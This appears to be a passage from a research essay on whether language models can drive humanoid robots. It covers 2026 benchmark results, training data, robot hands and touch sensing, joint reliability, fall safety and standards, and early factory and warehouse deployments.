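Newer models can control an entire humanoid, at least in simulation. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. It had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, and from these it could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

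GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its destination in every attempt. The models did much worse at ordinary housework. In 90 attempts between them, they got five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none finished putting laundry into a washing machine. Figure's robot had already loaded a real dishwasher in January, so the task was possible for a robot and the difficulty lay in how the models controlled theirs.

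Specialized models also kept their lead at complicated handling tasks in a simulated competition in the autumn, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four general models followed instructions and understood space better than specialized ones, but all four did worse than a specialized model called Paimon at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

These results depend on both the model and the software around it. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that Astra's performance varied greatly with the format in which it had to express movements and how it divided the work with other programs. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) notes that most studies of Astra focus on one benchmark or setting, so they give only a partial idea of what it can do.

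### The pace of progress

In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist who spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots, published a convenient benchmark called the "Humanoid Olympic Games". It consists of household tasks that Holson considered beyond the robots of the time, with bronze, silver and gold levels in five events: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work.

By December 2025, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple two-finger grippers. Its robots went through a self-closing door, used a key and washed a greasy pan, but they succeeded in only about half of their attempts across the tasks. The company had trained its model separately for each task, so the results are better evidence of how quickly a robot can learn a chosen task than of how well it can handle a new one.

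Two of the gold-level tasks remained undone, and in both cases the gripper was at least part of the problem. One was to hang up an inside-out dress shirt, but the gripper was too wide to go into the sleeve. The other was to peel an orange with the fingertips, but the robot needed a tool. Holson has since set a harder round of tasks, which robots had not completed by the summer of 2026.

Progress sped up further in the autumn. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index, in which language models now rank first and second. On five benchmarks the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 per cent in August 2025 to 25 per cent in August 2026, then to 43 per cent over the next three months.

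On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with physical robots, however, the best language model still finishes only one in ten. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing, or about three minutes and $12 per attempt. If nine in ten attempts succeeded, the cost per completed task would fall to about $13 even if the model became no faster or cheaper.

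Playground calculates that this could happen within a year if progress continues at its pace since September. At the average pace of the past two years, the best model would finish only about a quarter of the tasks by then. Three months is a short period to project from, and most of the jump came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, within eight days of each other. But a forecast based only on the slower trend would have missed that jump.

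### Where the training data could come from

Language models learned from internet text, but no comparable record of robot movements exists. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would take a person some 750 million hours to read. The American company Generalist said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of data on handling objects for its GEN-0 model, a very large collection for robotics. The text used for Llama 3 amounts to nearly 3,000 times as many hours, although an hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of handling objects.

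Teleoperation produces at most one hour of data for each hour of an operator's work. At that rate, 270,000 hours would take 135 people a year of full-time work, each with a robot. Recording people is much cheaper, because they work at normal speed and need only cameras or other sensors. According to 腾讯科技, Index grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, enough to exceed Generalist's 2025 total in less than six days.

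Video of people can teach a robot what to do and in which order. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that an earlier version of Helix learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone. Video is less useful for delicate handling, because it does not record how hard the fingers press, and a robot's hand may be unable to copy the movement. People also make different mistakes from robots, so video of them has few examples of how a robot should recover from its own. Helix 2.5 still needed data on each chore, though only half as much as Helix 02.

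Simulation works well for walking and balance because a robot's own joints and weight follow well-understood equations. Cloth, cables, liquids and the contact between a fingertip and a box are much harder to simulate. A small error in friction can determine whether a simulated object slips, and a model may learn a trick that works only in the simulator. Better simulation could therefore provide a great deal of training data for existing robots. Language models may help to build better simulators. 机器之心 describes an experiment in which Astra used recordings of a real robot to reconstruct the scene and estimate physical properties for a simulator.

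Variety in training data seems to matter more than quantity. In 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University found that a robot's success in new places improved steadily with the number of different places and objects in its training data, while extra demonstrations in the same place soon added little. In 2025, Physical Intelligence similarly found that its π0.5 model, after training in about 100 different environments, did almost as well in a new home as a version trained in that home.

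Figure claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and a model's error. It trained models on one, two, four and eight units of Index data and kept everything else the same. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the next movements, and a curve fitted to the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. But this tests the curve over only one further doubling, and the curve doesn't predict how many chores a robot will complete.

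To tidy all 14 toys in 98.6 per cent of attempts, the robot must fail on only one toy in 1,000, compared with about one in 16 now. If each doubling of data halved the failure rate, this would take six doublings, or 64 times as much data. If each doubling reduced failures by only a fifth, it would take nearly 19 doublings, or about 400,000 times as much. Figure's results don't show which estimate is closer. Practice on robots could also reduce failures faster than more human video does.

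### From remote work to operating machines

Binder argues that a general AI could operate robots because it could already do every remote job. Remote jobs as different as mechanical engineering and animation require real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning. An AI with these skills could operate a suitable machine if someone gave it one.

The argument's weakest assumption is that remote work requires real-time control. A mechanical engineer has to know how a bracket will bend but can take an hour to calculate it, and an animator can redraw a falling cup until it looks right. The remote workers who need split-second control are those who fly drones or operate robots, like the staff in Manila who help the shelf-stacking robots. If a general AI must be able to do those jobs too, Binder's conclusion is almost true by definition, but general AI becomes harder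 to achieve. Under a looser definition, an AI that could do only office work might count as general and still be unable to catch a slipping box.

There is some evidence that AI models that are good at other tasks also tend to be good at controlling robots. Playground compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their results in coding and in robot control. But the newest leading models control robots much better than their coding results would predict. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a robot rating 317 points higher than its predecessor GPT-6 Astra, although its average percentile in coding is only seven points higher, at 86. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose much more, from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Playground suggests that some developers may now train their models specifically to control robots, though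 its data cannot confirm this.

Wang Qian, founder of the Chinese robotics company X Square Robot, makes a stronger version of the same objection in *GPT-6能取代具身模型？* (赵, 2026). Wang says Astra's abilities are not a by-product of general intelligence, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been buying large amounts of robot data since early 2025. Wang argues that skill comes from data in each field, and that models became good at programming because developers gave them huge amounts of code, not because they were good at conversation. Wang's company sells specialized robot models and has an interest in this conclusion, but Wang concedes that Astra demonstrates the value of general training data for robots.

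If Wang is right, a general AI might not be able to operate a robot when it first masters office work. Binder's conclusion could still hold soon afterwards, because the AI's developers would have a strong incentive to add the missing training. The autumn's results suggest that such training can work within months.

Speed is a more concrete obstacle. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Galbot's team had Astra control a simulated humanoid for 30 seconds. This took 250 requests to the model, and each answer took 40 seconds on average, so the team froze the simulation while it waited. The run took about two and three quarter hours, which means Astra would have had to answer more than 300 times as fast to keep up with a real robot. In another experiment that 机器之心 describes, Astra tried to control a walking four-legged robot 50 times a second,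 and the attempt lasted five seconds.

Faster chips and smaller models will reduce the delay, but a general AI doesn't need to control every movement itself. Galbot's team also let Astra choose the targets and position the gripper while π0.5 carried out the movements. This combination succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts on a set of gripper tasks and 38.7 per cent on tasks for a mobile robot, which is still too low for most paid work. Han Zheng, who runs a robotics start-up, explains in *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) that the job fails if the lower-level skills are unreliable, however good the plan.

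A general AI could improve those skills by doing the work of a robotics engineer. It could write control programs, build simulations, examine failures and train a small, fast model for each type of job. Most of this is desk work, so the inference from AI doing remote work to AI operating robots is much easier to defend here. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gives an early example. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog by itself. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the tasks that teams of Anthropic employees had managed, about 20 times as fast as the fastest team. *Project Fetch* also says that language models are still far from having solved robotics.

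An AI engineer would still need physical robots for testing and practice, and they can't practise faster than real time. A thousand robots working around the clock would produce 24,000 hours of experience a day, which is a lot for one type of job but not for thousands of different ones. There may not be enough robots to practise on before general AI arrives, but afterwards each robot at work could also collect data.

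An AI may also have trouble learning the tacit skill in manual work, the know-how that people can't easily put into words. An experienced plumber, for example, can feel how much further a fitting will turn before it cracks. Remote work involves tacit skill too, such as an editor's sense of when a sentence is clumsy, and language models have picked up much of that from examples. Examples of plumbing may be harder to learn from, because a video doesn't record the force on the wrench, whereas a text contains every word the editor chose.

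Current models have trouble with this kind of skill. Xu Huazhe, whose robotics company tested Astra, said in a panel discussion reported by 母 that the model could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but could not stack boxes or fold clothes. Xu concluded that it understands objects and space well but is weaker at physical interaction. In the simulated competition, general models recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold it by the handles, they lifted it easily. The instruction gave them knowledge they lacked, but one like it probably would not have helped much with the puzzle piece.

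General models have started to learn while they work, and this practice could teach them what words can't. 机器之心's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (2026) describes RoboICL, a method that gives Astra a few demonstrations and a running record of what the robot has just done, without changing the model. The failure with the laundry after five practice attempts suggests that this kind of learning is still limited. Human apprentices also need years of practice, and each has to start from the beginning. But once an AI has learned to tighten a fitting, every robot with the same hands can use the skill immediately, while a robot with different hands may need to practise again.

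## Hands, touch, wear and falls: what robot bodies still lack

People who expect robots' bodies to hold back automation point mainly to hands, durability and the danger of falls. Even with a perfect AI model, a robot can't feel a screw thread if its fingers have no touch sensors, or finish a shift with a broken elbow.

### Human and robot hands

The best robot hands now have about as many joints as a human hand, but they are much weaker, have far fewer touch sensors and wear out quickly. The table gives typical figures for people alongside figures from *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of more than 40 robot hands. Most of the robot figures come from manufacturers.

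| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | More than 20 | 6 on simple models, 20–22 on leading ones |
| Fingertip force in a pinch | 50–70 N | 15–20 N on two leading models |
| Grip force | 300–500 N | 70 N on BrainCo's Revo 3 |
| Fastest finger movement | About 2,000° a second | 3,500° a second on one research hand |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors | Up to about 1,500 sensing points on Xiaomi's hand |
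| Service life | Decades | 300,000–500,000 grasps |

Force is a bigger concern than speed for robot hands. By the friction formula used for the box, two fingertips that each press with 20 newtons can hold about 2 kilograms if the coefficient of friction is 0.5. A person who pinches with 60 newtons can hold about 6 kilograms with the same friction. The fast research hand, built at the German Aerospace Center, gets its speed by storing energy in springs and releasing it suddenly. It also survived a blow from a 500-gram hammer.

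Counting joints or types of grasp can give too favourable a picture. One cheap research hand can form all 33 grasps in a standard list, but its fingertips press with only 2.1 newtons on average, enough to pinch an object of about 220 grams. More joints seem to help up to a point. Xiaomi analysed 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom had 15 to 38 per cent higher rates of stable grasping than hands with 6 to 15. It found little further gain beyond 23. Xiaomi makes a hand with 21, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

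Robot hands are closer to human hands in mechanics than in touch. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) found that two five-fingered robot hands come close to the human hand in joints and motors, but that robots are still worse than humans at sensory feedback, control and learning.

### Where to put the motors

A human hand is strong for its size because most of its force comes from muscles in the forearm. Designers of robot hands can copy this arrangement or put the motors in the hand itself.

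Putting a small motor at each joint of a robot hand lets every joint move independently and keeps the link between motor and joint simple, which makes the hand easier to simulate and train. But a finger has little room for a motor and loses heat slowly, which limits its force. Such a hand also needs 16 to 20 motors, often only 6 to 8 millimetres across, and Pei identifies these as the largest part of a dexterous hand's cost.

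A cheaper design uses rigid linkages, which typically let six motors move 11 or 12 joints. These hands are stiff, strong and easy to make, and one model costs about $930. But joints that share a motor can't move separately, so the hands are poor at spreading their fingers or rolling an object between them.

Tendon-driven hands have their motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables. This allows the hand to be light and have many joints, but the cables rub, stretch and go slack, so they need regular tensioning and calibration. *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025) argues for linkages instead because they can last longer and are easier to maintain. Several new hands combine methods. Xiaomi's hand uses tendons to close the fingers with force, in a system of 26 motors.

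The simplest robot hand is a gripper with two parallel fingers that open and close. Brooks notes that it is still the dominant design some sixty years after engineers developed it, and that the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are also common in packing. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers with enough strength, force and service life for industrial use.

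A gripper cannot turn or shift an object while holding it, as a human hand can. A person who picks up a screwdriver the wrong way round can turn it with their fingers, but a robot with a gripper has to put it down and pick it up again, or pass it to its other arm. This takes time but rarely makes the task impossible.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks argues that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity because their training leaves out touch. The companies building them hope to repeat the success of AI in speech, images and language, where models learned from enormous amounts of data. But Brooks says that in all three fields, engineers first converted the raw signal into a form that suited the learning system. Speech recognition programs, for example, usually divide sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and then into frequency bands. These techniques grew out of telephone engineering,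 which had already established which parts of the signal a listener needs.

People have long recorded and shared sounds, pictures and words, but they have no comparable way to store a touch and replay it.

To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Each fingertip has about 1,000 of the hand's 17,000 touch receptors, and different kinds respond to pressure, stretching and vibration.

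Brooks adds that robots may be learning the wrong thing. Most learned controllers turn the latest sensor readings directly into a movement. A person seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, such as by pushing a plug until it clicks, then letting go.

The match experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster, but weaker evidence that robots need it. The woman lit the match even though it was her first day without feeling in her fingertips and she had no time to practise. She could still feel forces through her muscles, which many robots can do only crudely.

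A reader of Brooks's essay raised the case of a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and far from what factory work or nursing requires. He pointed out that nobody without touch can reach into a bag's inner pocket, recognize the objects there and pull out the right one.

### How much work needs a sense of touch?

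Many people do skilled manual work with very simple hands. A split-hook prosthesis has two rigid fingers that the wearer opens by pulling a cable with the shoulder, and people use them to farm, weld and work on building sites. The hook has no touch sensors, but the wearer can feel some of the force through the cable. This suggests a robot needs a way to measure force more than it needs thousands of sensors in its skin.

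Robots can also do some jobs without hands. An engineer can bolt a welding torch directly to a factory arm's wrist. Automatic screwdrivers measure torque and stop when a screw enters its thread at the wrong angle, a mistake that a person would notice by feel. Such tools work best when a factory repeats the same operation many times. A repair robot would need a rack of them and a quick way to switch between them.

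Touch sensors have improved a great deal. Digit 360, a sensor the size of a fingertip, uses a camera to record how a soft surface deforms. It has about 8.3 million sensing points and detects forces of about a thousandth of a newton. Covering a whole hand with such sensors would be hard, but it may not be necessary. In one experiment that Pei describes, researchers cut the number of sensors on a robot hand from 92 to 21, and the hand kept 93 per cent of its performance.

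Training with touch has also become more common since Brooks published his essay in September 2025. A model called FTP-1 was trained on about 3,000 hours of touch data from 21 kinds of sensor, and it outperformed comparison models by 31 per cent with sensors that were not in its training data. An earlier model, T3, used touch to fit parts with several pins into sockets with less than a millimetre to spare, and did 53 per cent better than models without touch. These results weaken Brooks's claim that the field is collecting the wrong data, but support the claim that touch matters.

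Data is still scarce. FTP-1's 3,000 hours are about 1 per cent of the 270,000 hours of handling data that Generalist had in 2025. Sensors also differ so much that a recording made with one is hard to use with another. Simulation can't yet make up for the shortage. A robot hand that had learned in simulation to grasp by touch alone succeeded with real objects only 27 per cent of the time. Pei also notes that most models that use touch have worked with grippers or on insertion tasks, and few with hands that have 20 or more joints.

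Brooks's objection is strongest for work done out of sight. A mechanic may have to plug in a connector behind a flange or start a nut deep inside a cabinet, where the hand blocks the only view. A small camera on the finger could help if there is room, but once the parts meet, the robot has to sense whether the nut has caught the thread. Human remote operators have the same difficulty, so a more intelligent controller would not remove it.

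Another difficulty with cables is that they change shape whenever the robot moves them. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires for a car's electrical harness, but people still lay the wires along their routes. Laboratory robots are only beginning to press single wires into clips. Touch would help a robot notice that a cable has snagged, but the robot also has to predict how the rest of the cable will move, which is a problem of control. A better AI model could therefore help more with a visible harness than with a hidden connector.

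### Wear and mean time between failures

A robot hand has to be reliable as well as able to do the job. Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is total operating time divided by the number of failures. If ten robots work for 1,000 hours each and have 20 failures between them, the MTBF is 500 hours.

More parts mean more failures. If a robot has n similar joints and stops when any one of them breaks, then

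MTBF of the robot = MTBF of one joint / n

Makers of factory arms often advertise a mean time between failures of 50,000 hours or more. If an arm with six joints averages 60,000 hours and fails only in its joints, each joint averages 360,000 hours. A humanoid with equally reliable joints, 30 in its body and 20 in each hand, would average about 5,100 hours between failures, or seven months of work around the clock. It would fail nearly 12 times as often as the arm.

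The small joints of a walking robot are unlikely to be that reliable. Many robot joints use strain-wave gears, in which a thin metal cup flexes with every turn. Harmonic Drive, a leading manufacturer, rates some of its standard gears for 7,000 hours at full rated load, by which time about 10 per cent will have failed. If 30 gears all worked at that load, the chance that none had failed by then would be 0.9³⁰, or 4 per cent. Halving the load makes such a gear last about eight times as long, so gears in robots that do light work should last much longer. Stumbles shorten a gear's life, because they can briefly put several times the normal load on a joint.

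These are ratings and calculations, because makers of humanoid robots publish very little about how often joints fail at work. Figure, a partial exception, reported that the forearm was the most common point of failure in its robots at a BMW factory.

The available figures for hands are worse. Pei cites robot installers who say that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. A warehouse robot may make 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. At that rate, a hand that lasts for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps would wear out in one to two months. A hand's actual life could be longer or shorter, because manufacturers don't all use the same test load or definition of failure. One open-source hand completed 10,000 cycles without failing, which is good for a research hand but amounts to about a day's work in a warehouse.

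A person who makes 9,000 grasps a day, 250 days a year, makes nearly 70 million in a 30-year career. Simple industrial grippers can last 10 million cycles or more, so the short life of robot hands is a weakness of small, complicated fingers rather than of machines in general.

### One failure a week

In the conversation with Cotra, Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week before an elbow motor wears out and it has to go back to the factory. A company that keeps 100 such robots working around the clock would have about 100 failures a week, or 14 a day. The cost depends mainly on how long each failure keeps a robot out of work.

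| Time out of work per failure | Availability | Spare robots needed to keep 100 working |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, to swap a module on site | 99.9% | Fewer than 1 |
| 4 hours, for a repair on site | 98% | 2 or 3 |
| 3 days, at a repair centre | 70% | 43 |
| 1 week, at the factory | 50% | 100 |

Availability here is MTBF / (MTBF + time out of work), where MTBF, the mean time between failures, is 168 hours. The numbers of spares are averages, so a company would need a few more for days when more robots than usual are out of work.

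If 100 robots each fail once a week and each repair takes a technician two hours, the company needs five full-time technicians and 5,200 replacement parts a year. Working around the clock at human speed, the robots would do the jobs of about 420 full-time workers, and the number of technicians would be manageable. At one eighth of human speed they would do the jobs of only 52, and one technician for every ten jobs would be a serious expense. If each robot failed once every six months instead, a single technician could look after about 500 robots.

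More broadly, Lee argues that a human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years in a wide range of conditions, and that a cut finger heals by itself. No manufacturer knows how to make a steel and plastic hand that does this. Robots need a supply of parts and people to fit them, so Lee expects people and robots to complement each other for a long time. Lee adds that a simpler machine can often do 90 per cent of a job, is cheaper and easier to repair, and needs a person only to bring it a box of parts.

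But machines can last for decades without healing. Airliners often fly for 25 years because mechanics inspect them and replace parts before they fail. Mechanics could maintain robots the same way if designers made the hands, forearms and motors easy to replace. Some hands already have touch sensors that a technician can replace without taking the finger apart, and another has tendons with quick-release connectors.

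Robots could eventually do the repairs too. Suppose a robot took 16 hours per repair, eight times as long as a technician. If each robot failed once a week, the fleet would spend about a tenth of its working time on repairs, which a company could probably accept. But it is unclear whether robots could do the repairs at all. Replacing a whole forearm with one plug and four bolts is fairly easy, whereas threading a new tendon through a finger requires dexterity that robots lack. Until robots can manage such work, a large fleet will need human technicians even if a general AI runs everything else.

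### Why balancing robots are dangerous

When a factory arm behaves unexpectedly, the usual safe response is to cut its power, and brakes then hold the joints still. A legged humanoid needs power to balance, so an emergency stop can make it fall and cause an accident.

A 90-kilogram robot that is 1.7 metres tall has its centre of mass about 0.85 metres above the floor. If it topples like a rigid pole, it releases

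E = mgh = 90 × 9.8 × 0.85 ≈ 750 joules

A 10-kilogram weight would have to fall more than 7 metres to release as much.

This energy grows quickly with size. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy, and Brooks points out that moving it in the same way then takes eight times as much energy. The larger robot also falls twice as far, so its fall releases 16 times as much energy. A half-size version of the robot above would weigh 11 kilograms and release only 47 joules. Videos of people standing next to small humanoids are therefore poor evidence that full-size ones are safe.

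A humanoid's motors can make a fall more dangerous. When the robot stumbles, its controller drives the legs hard to regain balance. If it falls anyway, the legs may still be moving fast when they hit someone. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot.

A common safety model gives the highest speed at which a robot may hit someone as

v = F / √(k·M), with M = m_r·m_h / (m_r + m_h)

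where F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of that part of the body, m_r is the effective mass of the moving part of the robot and m_h is that of the part of the person. As *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains, heavier robot parts lower the safe speed. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for arms that work near people, allows 280 newtons in a brief impact on the chest and uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may then move at 0.63 metres per second.

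The top of the toppling robot has an effective mass of about 30 kilograms and a speed limit of 0.43 metres per second. The robot's head is moving at almost 4 metres per second by the time it has fallen to the height of a standing person's chest. In this model, the impact force is about nine times the force limit.

Engineers have made falls much less damaging to the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a controller that turns the body and uses an arm to protect the head and hands. In more than 5,000 test scenarios, it reduced peak contact force by 68 per cent and peak joint torque by 78 per cent, compared with a controller that kept trying to walk. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid with soft protectors went through slips, trips and power failures without structural damage. Such protection should make robots last longer, but it doesn't make a fall safe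 for someone underneath. Even a 68 per cent reduction would leave the force in the example above at nearly three times the limit.

The safest approach is to make sure that the robot can't fall on anyone. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility's new Digit 5 monitors its surroundings for people and can move away, stop or sit down. A loss of power does little harm once the robot is sitting, but it has to sit down in time. If this takes two seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second comes 3 metres closer in that time.

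Earlier versions of Agility's Digit robot had to work behind barriers. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says that no warehouse can put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. According to the same article, legged robots are still less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones. Agility is also adding safety measures outside the robot, including a pendant that lets a supervisor stop it and sensors that watch the wider workplace (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*).

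### Safety standards

Existing safety standards don't fully cover these machines. According to a proposal on the website of the British trade body MTA, ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, doesn't deal with the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes vehicles that have to balance, and ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial workplaces.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry *Robotics — Part 1*. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, which still has to pass a wider vote and final approval. It will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. A separate Part 2 will cover how companies install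 and use them.

When ISO finishes Part 1, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It will not cover homes, underground work, freezers, places with explosive dust or gas, or robots that a person drives entirely by remote control. ISO 13482 covers robots in homes and public places. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* shows that a revised version, which addresses physical contact between robots and people, had reached the approval stage by June 2026.

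ISO has finished one standard for legged robots, ISO 18646-5, which DIN's *Robotics* (2026) lists as a July 2026 edition. It covers tests of how well the robots walk, but its scope, as ISS gives it, explicitly excludes checking whether they are safe.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to start working without cages within 18 months of October 2026, but judged that the safety standards were nowhere near ready. The article also quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares AI training data, who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting and learning from rare failures. A standard can specify how quickly a robot must stop, but showing that the robot will recognize a child behind a sofa takes a great deal of operating experience.

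A humanoid on a broad wheeled base stays upright when someone cuts the power, which avoids the hardest part of the problem. Its arms can still hurt people, and Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, says even those have great difficulty getting safety approval.

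## What robots do in paid work now

A robot that is safe enough to work near people must also do enough work to be worth using. Employers judge this by how much it does in an hour compared with a person and how often someone has to help it.

### How small losses multiply

Speed alone doesn't determine a robot's output. Some attempts fail, and the robot spends part of the shift charging or waiting for repairs. It also loses time to interventions, occasions on which a person must help or correct a robot that was working by itself. A robot's output relative to a person's is roughly

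R = s · q · A · (1 − i·d)

where s is its speed relative to a person, q is its success rate, A is its availability, i is the number of interventions per hour of operation and d is the time each one takes, in hours.

Suppose a person moves 60 boxes an hour, and a robot works at 75 per cent of that speed, succeeds 95 per cent of the time, is available for 85 per cent of the shift, and needs five minutes of help twice an hour. None of these figures looks bad by itself.

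| Loss | Share that remains | Boxes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None (a person) | 100% | 60 |
| Lower speed | 75% | 45 |
| Failed attempts | 95% | 43 |
| Charging and repairs | 85% | 36 |
| Waiting for help | 83% | 30 |

The robot does half as much work as a person. It also takes up about 8.5 minutes of a helper's time per scheduled hour, when the helper could have moved eight or nine boxes. Subtracting those from the robot's hourly total leaves about 22 boxes, or 36 per cent of a person's output.

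The losses are often connected. If every intervention follows a failed attempt, a robot that stopped failing would also stop needing help. Raising its success rate by five percentage points would then increase output by about a quarter, from 30 boxes an hour to 38.

If it were on duty around the clock, this robot would still do 84 hours' worth of work a week, as much as two full-time workers. That is useful in a warehouse where trailers can wait overnight for unloading, but not on an assembly line, where the robot has to finish before the next car arrives.

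Robot makers seldom publish all of these figures. In October 2026, AgiBot, a large humanoid manufacturer in Shanghai, proposed its own measure of productive work. The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026) takes this as a sign that the industry is moving away from simply counting robots.

### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

The best documented humanoid deployments involve simple handling tasks, and nearly all the figures come from the companies that make the robots.

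| Robot | Workplace | Task | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | BMW, South Carolina | Loading metal parts for welding | Two robots, 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts |
| Digit | GXO, Georgia | Moving totes (plastic crates) to a conveyor | Over 100,000 totes by November 2025 |
| Walker S2 | Factories in China | Stacking boxes, checking quality | 30–50% of a person's output |
| Xiaomi's humanoid | Xiaomi's car factory | Fitting nuts | 90.2% success in a three-hour run |
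| AgiBot's robots | Longcheer, Nanchang | Loading and unloading a tablet production line | Eight robots, six days around the clock |

Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the most detail on robots in paid work. Figure's robots worked ten-hour shifts, Monday to Friday, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg. In each cycle, a robot took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary factory arms welded them. The robot had about two seconds to place each part within 5 millimetres of its target.

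Figure set a target of 84 seconds per cycle, with up to 37 seconds for loading. The robot had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles and finish each shift without anyone pausing or resetting it. Figure published these targets but not how often the robots met them.

The robots loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or roughly 24 sets of three per hour, compared with 43 at the target pace. The hours may include time spent waiting for the line, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the robots were too slow. They contributed to about 30,000 cars, or about one set per car, so they may have loaded every set the line needed.

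The 1,250 hours amount to 125 ten-hour shifts. This matches the six months of daily work Figure mentions if only one robot worked at a time, although Assembly Magazine (2025) counts two robots in the project. At 24 sets an hour, a 99 per cent success rate would still allow two badly loaded sets per shift. To also meet the target of no interventions, the robot would have had to notice and correct these errors itself.

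Digit's record at GXO is longer but less detailed. Agility's robots began paid work at the warehouse in Flowery Branch in June 2024. About 17 months later, Agility announced that they had moved more than 100,000 totes, an average of about 270 per weekday for the whole site. A person moving one tote a minute could do that in four and a half hours. Here too, the robots may have spent much of their time waiting for totes.

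Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that the company's Walker S2 robot was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks. UBTech hoped to reach 80 per cent by 2027. Of the five records in the table, this is the only one that compares a robot directly with a person.

In a three-hour test that Xiaomi described in March 2026, its robot kept up with a production line's 76-second cycle. It succeeded in 90.2 per cent of cycles, so about 14 of the roughly 142 cycles failed, or about one every 13 minutes. Someone would have to correct each failure before the part moved on, unless the robot could do it within the 76 seconds.

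AgiBot's test in June 2026 shows how quickly several robots can gain experience. Eight robots working around the clock from 23 to 28 June could have worked up to 1,152 hours in total, almost as many as Figure's robots did at BMW. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that they positioned items to within a millimetre and told good products from faulty ones every time. Perfect sorting doesn't rule out dropped items, and the article doesn't give the robots' hourly output or the number of interventions. It calls the run a "prototype validation", although AgiBot's senior vice-president Yao Maoqing describes it as real production work.

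Setup time may matter as much to an employer as a robot's speed. AgiBot took about four months to get its first workstation running but only one to two weeks to copy it. A factory with hundreds of identical stations can spread those four months over all of them, but a small workshop with one station of each kind can't. A general AI that did most of the engineering could help such a workshop more than a faster arm would.

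### Trials, contracts and plans

A successful trial doesn't always lead to steady work. BMW tested the Figure 02 robot at a plant for several weeks in 2024, then said that no Figure robots remained there and that it had no definite timetable for bringing them back. The robots returned in 2025 for the longer project, after which Figure retired the model.

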